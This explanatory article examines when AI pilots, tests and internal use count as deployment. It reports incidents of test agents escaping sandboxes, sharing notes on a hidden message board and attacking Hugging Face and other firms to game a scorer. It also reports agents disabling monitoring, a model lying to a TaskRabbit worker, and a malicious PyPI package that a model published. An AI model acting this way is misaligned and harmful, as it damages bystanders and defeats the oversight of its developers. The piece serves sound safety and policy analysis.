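# When a limited AI pilot counts as a deployment for safety purposes

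## Stages of access, safety gates and the ways a model can do harm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and the public is usually the last to use a new one. Before then, the developer tests it, the developer's staff work with it, and a few outside organisations may try it, which can go on for weeks or months. Yet many safety checks and legal duties start only at "deployment", meaning release to the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to the regulation of ordinary products, which is based on the assumptions that development ends before use begins and that the risk comes from use outside the company.

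Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, fits those assumptions badly. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), an early version first became available inside the company on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April. Even then, only a small group of cybersecurity partners received it. Anthropic had no plans at that point to sell it generally, because it expected wide access to speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers, so a check that applied only at general release would not have run. Yet Anthropic's own staff had "widely used" the model during the later stages of its development, according to a company statement quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno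 and colleagues, 2026).

### The usual stages

| Stage | Who has access |
|---|---|
| Training checkpoint (a saved copy of a model still in training) | The staff who run the training |
| Tests | The developer's evaluation staff, and sometimes outside researchers and auditors |
| Internal use | Employees, and other AI systems that the developer runs |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer has chosen |
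| Research preview (an early product that the developer describes as unfinished) | Real users outside the company, sometimes many of them |
| General release | Anyone who meets the ordinary terms of use |

Internal deployment means making a model available only within the organisation that developed it, while external deployment means making it available to anyone outside, whether a selected partner or the whole public. In a limited pilot, the developer restricts who can use the model, for how long or for what purpose, and hopes to learn something before releasing it more widely. Partner programmes and research previews are often limited pilots.

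The stages overlap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes several snapshots that went into provisional internal use "throughout late-stage training" and were used more widely over time. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which quotes the card, adds that some models may only ever be used inside the company. A model can also be at both ends of the table at once, because Delaney and colleagues count as internal use any case in which staff run a publicly released model with stronger abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters than customers get.

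The labels also have no agreed meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) equates deployment decisions with releasing a system, but then notes that the most advanced systems are often deployed internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, also count a model as internal if a few outside experts can access it. Charnock and colleagues go by a model's tasks instead of its users, and call it internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks inside the company, such as doing AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too.

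These differences change which models a rule would cover. If a company sells a model and also has it write the code that trains the next one, Charnock and colleagues would count the model as internally deployed, but Stix and colleagues would not. An unreleased model being tested by an outside laboratory would still fit Acharya and Delaney's definition, but not a strict reading of "exclusively". A developer's promise to check every model "before internal deployment" therefore commits it to little unless it says which definition it is using.

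The Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, made one attempt at a classification. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which first appeared in 2023, sorts releases into four types and gives a question for deciding each:

- **Open access.** Does the release include at least the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model?
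- **Restricted API and hosted access.** Can people reach the model only through an interface, platform or programming connection (an API) that the provider controls?
- **Closed development.** Do only internal personnel, and a limited number of outsiders who test the model, have access?
- **Research release.** Does the release exist to demonstrate a concept or technique, with limited function and a good deal of work still to do before any commercial use?

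The scheme is clear about who holds the weights, which matters because a provider cannot in practice recall a model that others have downloaded. It is much less helpful for the period before general release. Closed development covers both a checkpoint that five engineers can open and a model that the whole company uses daily, while restricted access covers both a trial with a dozen partners and a service with millions of subscribers. A research preview of a frontier product would usually count as restricted access too, since the Partnership reserves "research release" for artefacts of limited usefulness. The Partnership partly makes up for this by telling providers with a phased rollout to select their current stage and return to the guidance as their plans progress.

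Partnership on AI also publishes a checklist for frontier models in closed development. It advises providers to deploy such models "in limited, experimental environments" to study their effects before considering full deployment. This advice appears under research and development, ahead of a separate heading for pre-deployment work. On that view, a pilot gathers evidence for a later decision to deploy. But a pilot also releases the model to real people, so a provider could follow the checklist in good faith while outsiders used a model that had not yet gone through its full pre-deployment review.

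Exposure is a better starting point than these labels. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) described deployment as a large increase in a model's "exposure to the external world", and recommended that developers raise this exposure gradually as evidence of safety builds up. Here the term has a slightly broader meaning, the opportunity a model has to cause harm, given who can use it, what it can reach and what would stop it. A model's reach depends on its permissions, which are the systems, accounts, data and tools open to it. The safeguards that might stop it include refusal training, filters, access limits and monitoring. Exposure can be high even at a stage with few users. The paper warned that even a restricted, scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk if the model were sufficiently capable and poorly aligned.

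### Gates and reporting duties

A safety gate is a check that a model must pass before it may move to its next use. Someone must be able to refuse the move, and the next use must wait for that decision. The event that starts the check is its trigger, which may be a date, a planned release or a test result. For instance, several developers' policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

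In late November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The difference between willing and required matters because a company can lift a gate it set for itself, and may want to under commercial pressure, but it needs someone else's consent to lift a gate set by law. Either kind of gate blocks only the use it applies to, so a pause in general release does not, by itself, take a model away from the staff who already have it.

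A developer with a reporting duty must tell someone about a use but can continue it in the meantime. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also describe their plan for managing that risk and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. A company that accurately reported a high risk would meet its reporting duty, regardless of what its plan then required it to do.

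Delaney and colleagues would go further and have the developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with an argument that the model is safe to deploy. This requirement is close to a gate, and would become one if somebody had to accept the argument before staff could start work. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers share risk assessments with outsiders for comment. They also suggested a gate for a mature system, in which a risky training run could need the approval of an auditor or regulator.

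Reports are still somewhat useful. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure leaves a record outsiders can use to check a company's later claims, and they cite earlier research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. But if a model is stolen before a quarterly summary comes out, the summary can only help improve the next quarter's precautions, not recover the model.

### Four routes to harm

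Delaney and colleagues divide the risk from internal models into means, motive and opportunity, a scheme borrowed from criminal investigation. Means are the model's abilities. Motive belongs to whoever would do the harm, which may be a person or, in a looser sense, the model. Moving a model to a different stage of access mostly affects opportunity, and the effect differs for each route to harm.

**Users might misuse a model**, for example to plan a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon. This requires outside users but not a public release, since one careless or hostile partner organisation is enough. General release greatly increases the risk, because the developer then deals with large numbers of people it does not know. Tests before release suit misuse better than the other kinds of harm, because evaluators can try the harmful requests themselves and the developer can strengthen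 refusals and filters before outsiders get access.

**Theft of the model.** A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. RAND, an American research organisation, compares the weights to the crown jewels of a developer's work, which an attacker could exploit directly. For the public, the result resembles an unplanned open-access release. The weights can be stolen from the first checkpoint onward, before the model is released or even used. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But Acharya and Delaney argue that an internal model may be well ahead of anything on the market, and so a more attractive target.

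**Misuse by insiders.** Employees and contractors can misuse a model even if nobody outside the company has access to it. They may also have access to versions that customers never see, such as a "helpful-only" model, which complies with requests the public version would refuse. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of what they wrote about weaker internal safeguards was speculative because outsiders had little information. The system card for Mythos Preview has since confirmed that helpful-only snapshots existed during training and that Anthropic used one in a virology trial. The trial was legitimate safety testing, and it shows only that such versions exist, not that insiders have misused them. An insider could also tamper with the model itself. Stix and colleagues describe a rogue employee who subtly alters training data so that later models have a hidden loyalty to that employee.

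**Harmful action by the model itself.** A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Misalignment matters most in an agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools and little human direction between steps. A misaligned agent might sabotage research, corrupt the training of its successor or copy its own weights to an outside computer. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* argues that a model with privileged access and the ability to act alone poses an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from a human one. The risk depends heavily on the model's permissions, which can be wider inside the company than outside it, and hardly at all on the number of users. Kwon and Casper observe that a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or modify its production systems, while an internal research system might do both.

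Delaney and colleagues and Shevlane and colleagues both leave out incompetence, such as faulty code from a model that has taken on too hard a task. The exclusion makes little difference to the question of when harm first becomes possible, because an agent needs the same permissions to delete a database by mistake as to delete it in pursuit of its own aim.

### Chan's argument against relying on tests before release

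By 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had listed insiders, outsiders and the model itself as threats to plan for, and had remarked in passing that models might need evaluation before internal deployment. In January 2025, Lawrence Chan gave the first clear statement of what this means for release testing, in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often shortly before their release, so his criticism also applied to its own work.

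Chan began with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing these products before sale makes sense because the main danger is to consumers, who are not exposed to it until the product is sold. A powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it while it is still in the developer's hands. A test just before release does little about theft, because the weights could have been stolen at any time since training. If staff have already been using the model, the test also comes too late to prevent misuse by insiders or to catch a misaligned model that acted during training or internal use. Chan added that the risk of theft is the hardest of these to reverse. A company can end the risks from internal use or a public service by stopping it, but a trained model's weights remain worth stealing.

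Chan's argument about timing is hard to fault, but he did not show how likely any of these harms are and offered no incidents as evidence. Incidents have since occurred. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan called tests before release probably necessary, though insufficient. At a minimum, he wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Because a model could still be stolen during training, he also wanted developers to secure the weights they already had before they built anything more powerful.

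## Training runs and tests that reach outside systems

Chan wanted developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before their staff used it widely, but such a test can expose outsiders to the model. To test whether a model can break into computers, evaluators have to give it a computer to work from, software tools and usually a network. Training can require the same things, because developers now train models on long tasks that involve tools. A model may therefore be able to reach other people's systems weeks before anyone uses it for ordinary work.

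### The hired worker in the GPT-4 test

An early example is the testing of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became METR, examined whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the worker asked the model whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

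The model lied to a real worker, but its independence was partly staged. It could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its actions on the site. ARC also found that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and surviving without help. The test exposed one person who had not agreed to take part in an AI experiment, and the harm was slight. The researcher could also have declined to send any message that looked dangerous. By 2026, developers were running thousands of agents at once, often for many hours, and nobody could approve each step.

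### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI says it runs such tests before release to decide what safeguards a model needs. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

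About 95% of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company did not intend to release. A safety check required only before public release would never have applied to that model. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, but with its filters on.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal store of software packages, which could fetch files from outside. OpenAI assumed that this setup isolated the agents from the internet and from each other, but it did not isolate them from either.

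The first signs of trouble came in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the package store. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Others, which could browse through a controlled channel, found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but agents were already acting on Hugging Face's systems without permission while OpenAI was still training them.

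On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use took the store offline, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the public internet the next day.

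METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board in the package store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 units of the live system that processes datasets for the site's users, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face's own inquiry found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The agents also broke into an application that a customer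 of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored files in a stranger's account at another service.

The apparent motive was a better test score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as proof of success. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had obtained the strings, although OpenAI had set up no such check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI and Hugging Face both say the aim was to find the answers.

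METR's explanation is more detailed and draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and it expects that those agents made errors it did not catch. In both explanations, Hugging Face was a bystander that the attacking agents targeted because it might hold something useful. METR also found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

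OpenAI discovered the attack only after Hugging Face had stopped it. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its test agents' files only after a separate alert on 19 July, when the agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the credentials, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

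OpenAI says its customers use these models under different conditions. In its preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than one percent of the original rate when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. METR also thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, OpenAI's paying customers were better protected from its models in July than Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

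OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which did not cover the events in training or whether safeguards had worked. The account of the early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### The lawsuit and OpenAI's other cases

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. Bonta is asking for court orders requiring OpenAI to change those practices, penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation of the state's unfair competition law, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. He also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole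 community shares. Because the alleged wrongdoing took place in training and testing, his case does not depend on OpenAI having released the research model.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Similar incidents at other organisations give this reply some support. But a problem the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee, and OpenAI had its own warnings from May onward.

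The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators of more than 80. OpenAI started publishing cases under a new disclosure framework in September, beginning with six (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By mid-October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

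One of the June cases involved a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The November 2026 Information Age article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent breached the portal and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". It is unclear whether the agent was in training, under test or doing internal work. The answer would make little difference to the Australian government, but it determines which safety check could have helped. For example, a check before internal use would have come too late for an agent still in training.

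The better-documented cases fall at three different stages:

| Case | Stage | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet and use exposed credentials, May 2026 | Training | Hugging Face, OpenAI's package store |
| Agents take administrator control of the package store, June 2026 | Test | OpenAI |
| Agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Test | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, an account at another service |
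| Agents take over parts of the research systems, 19 July 2026 | Test | OpenAI |
| Agents suppress alerts and disable monitoring, disclosed in October 2026 | Internal use | OpenAI |
| Agent breaches the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear | Australian government |

The remaining cases would be easier to classify if developers reported them in a common format. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has said that neither it nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation and deployment.

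### Claude models and real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

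All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises that the same outside partner had built. In these, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, and neither company noticed. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have.

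Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that the model deleted records. In every run, the model identified the system as real at some point in its reasoning but continued.

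Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it was not looking for. Its exercise included a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

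In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic initially found it encouraging that the model stopped. But when its researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

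Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. Its first report covered three organisations, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions either. A harmful test can evidently go undetected for months if nobody looks for signs that it has left the test environment.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told that nothing they encountered was real. But after further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. Giving Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was on the real internet did little to change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer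 models. Both explanations can be true, since the models' behaviour made harm likely once the connection was open.

### Assumed boundaries

Evaluators testing a model for dangerous abilities deliberately remove many of its safeguards, because filters would hide what it can do. The safety of the test then depends almost entirely on what the model can reach. Anthropic says that running models without their usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

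A test can expose outside systems when evaluators assume that it is isolated and don't check. Anthropic and its partner could have found the open connection by trying to load an outside website from a test machine before the first run, but each could have believed that the other had checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, a reading supported by the fact that one partner built all four exercises.

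OpenAI's boundary would have been harder to verify, because its agents got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which an inspection in advance might well have missed. By early July, though, agents had already used the package store to reach the internet during training and had taken control of the store in a test. OpenAI fixed those particular weaknesses and kept using the store to supply the agents with software. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board at the time. Since the incident, it has removed the store from this research environment and made other changes to its safeguards.

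Evaluators therefore also need to watch a test as it runs, with someone ready to stop it. But monitoring can fail. When Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor on the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, also introduced since the incidents, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's own tests.

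### The need for realistic tests

Evaluators make the serious objection that they cannot measure dangerous abilities without realistic tests. A model tested without tools, or with filters that refuse every request, may look harmless, and a developer that relies on the result may release it with too few safeguards. The release would then expose many more people to the risk than any test would.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had acted on this reasoning. In July 2026 it gave models open internet access during a cyber exercise so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code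 into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes this deliberate access from the accidental access in Anthropic's own tests. AISI knew the network was open but assumed that the agents would not use it against real people. It had made that judgement for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit it quickly enough. Its security team ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

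The incidents also show why evaluators value realistic tests. Anthropic did not learn from its pre-release checks that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, and it could not determine from later simulations how newer models would act on the real internet. In those simulations, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

Even so, the reply is a weaker defense than it appears. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their agents off the open internet in these exercises, so the access that led to harm was not part of what they were measuring. AISI did want its agents to have tools from the internet, but it could have supplied them without letting the agents write to strangers. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber exercises, where evaluators will have to justify internet access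 each time. These controls will probably make the exercises less realistic, since a real attacker can contact anyone. Clearer instructions would reduce realism much less. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had explained which systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic has also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If Anthropic enforces them, these tests will have to pass a safety check before they start.

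## Use of new models inside the developer

An AI developer's staff start using a new model for ordinary work after its first tests, and often while those tests are still running. This work includes writing the software that trains models, running experiments and maintaining the computers that hold the weights. A mistake that would stay inside the sandbox in a well-run test can therefore reach the systems the company depends on, including those that keep its models secure.

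### How internal use grows

Internal use usually starts with a few researchers trying out a checkpoint. If it is useful, more colleagues ask for access and connect it to their code and tools. Later, staff may leave agents to work alone for hours, writing code, running experiments and producing data to train the next model. Each step is a small extension of the one before, so a company could date "deployment" from any of them.

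Kwon and Casper explain that the process has so few natural breaks because staff put much less pressure on a developer to release distinct versions than customers do. Customers build products on a model and need it to stay stable. The developer can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems without announcing anything, until the results of an early safety check no longer describe the model or its permissions.

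Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use the model more widely as an agent, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. By 7 April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out, staff were using the model in research, model training, security and the safeguards for other models, sometimes with little human involvement. According to Anthropic's system card, the model had proved unusually reliable in tests and early use, so staff often gave it wider permissions and checked on it less than earlier models. Much of its exposure therefore came after the review.

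Companies have strong reasons to let this happen. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that a company able to automate their work would pull further and further ahead of its competitors. Kwon and Casper report Amodei's estimate that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's code. They also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

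Stix and colleagues also predicted that developers would keep some of their best models entirely to themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, which it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, and that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) highlights two of Anthropic's measurements. Model 2 was only slightly ahead of the company's other models on a general index of ability, but it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for internal work. If so, a general measure of ability would understate its importance inside the company.

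### The interval before release

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, and spent much of that time testing it and training it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Only selected partners received it then, so the gap before any general release would be at least six weeks.

Internal use of Claude Opus 4.6 has no clear starting date because staff used a series of snapshots during late training. An early version was already taking part in cyber tests in January 2026, and Anthropic released the finished model in February. Model 2's period of internal-only use has no end date, so a check before public release would never apply to it.

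These intervals are a poor guide to exposure. Six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview probably gave more opportunity for serious harm than six months with GPT-4, because Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, and staff let it work on the company's own systems. In ARC's test, GPT-4 needed a researcher to carry out its actions.

Published safety reports can become out of date even when staff use a new model for only a short time before its announcement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Staff gained access to Mythos Preview that same month, but Anthropic did not publish its risk assessment of the new model until the day it announced it. In March, the published argument therefore covered a weaker model than the one staff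 were using.

### Internal and external use compared

Kwon and Casper compare the two kinds of use on several points, of which these matter most here:

| | External use | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, content filters and usage limits | Often fewer restrictions, and sometimes "helpful-only" models |
| Permissions | Limited access through an interface that the developer controls and logs | Sometimes private code, training runs and other AI systems |
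| Control of the model's instructions | Customers work within the developer's limits | Some staff can rewrite the basic instructions or connect new tools |
| Tasks | Services for customers, with little access to sensitive systems | AI research, company strategy and analysis of private user data |
| Outside visibility | Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can spot problems | Outsiders depend on what the company discloses |

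The right-hand column describes what internal use can involve, though not every employee's use involves all of it. An engineer who asks a model to tidy a spreadsheet may have no more access than a customer. But the widest permissions and the weakest safeguards are both more likely inside the company.

**Helpful-only models** are the clearest example of weaker safeguards. A developer makes one by omitting or reversing the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Such a model may do exactly what its user wants, so it isn't necessarily misaligned. But its safe use depends on the user's good intentions, so the developer has to control who can use it.

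Safeguards can also be missing by mistake. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026, so for eleven months contractors lacked a protection that the public had. The 133 million figure counts all the unfiltered contractor conversations, whether or not they were dangerous.

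Models used inside the company that developed them can have very wide permissions. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview could not control who or what was allowed into a system. It still had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions that the company was worried about, including hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself to an outside computer. Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of these actions.

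The difference in outside visibility affects risk assessment. METR's confidence that Opus 4.6 posed little risk rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR also agreed with Anthropic that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because nobody had publicly reported it automating research in any key field. METR thought Anthropic's own evidence for this claim was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. Model 2 cannot build up such a public record while only Anthropic's staff use it.

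The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in October, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that Anthropic had begun giving six staff from METR, a third-party evaluator, almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. It also gave them work computers and office space. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

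Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects the public even if the model is never released, because staff use it to build the models that customers get later. If an internal model corrupts training data or produces unreliable safety research, its publicly released successor could be flawed as a result. Testing the successor might reveal the flaws, but the same problems may also have affected the evaluators' tools.

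### Anthropic's assessments and METR's reviews

Anthropic estimates the risk from a misaligned model by separately assessing how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the company's monitoring and security are to stop it. In April 2026 it put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks in a model of this ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

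Part of the argument relied on earlier models. Anthropic had seen no sign that those models consistently pursued dangerous aims, and it expected a similar model trained in a similar way to behave similarly. But Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than previous models had been, so the company gave this argument less weight than it had before. Each large jump in ability weakens the argument, and staff use the more capable model before the public does.

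Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also judged that the kinds of misalignment it considered most plausible were more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. This comparison leaves out deliberate misuse by customers, which could still make public release more dangerous than internal use for some models.

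*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October review of the misalignment estimate. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

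The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR's staff received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement gives limited reassurance about future models. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, the developer needs to know when it gains them, and the reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the change.

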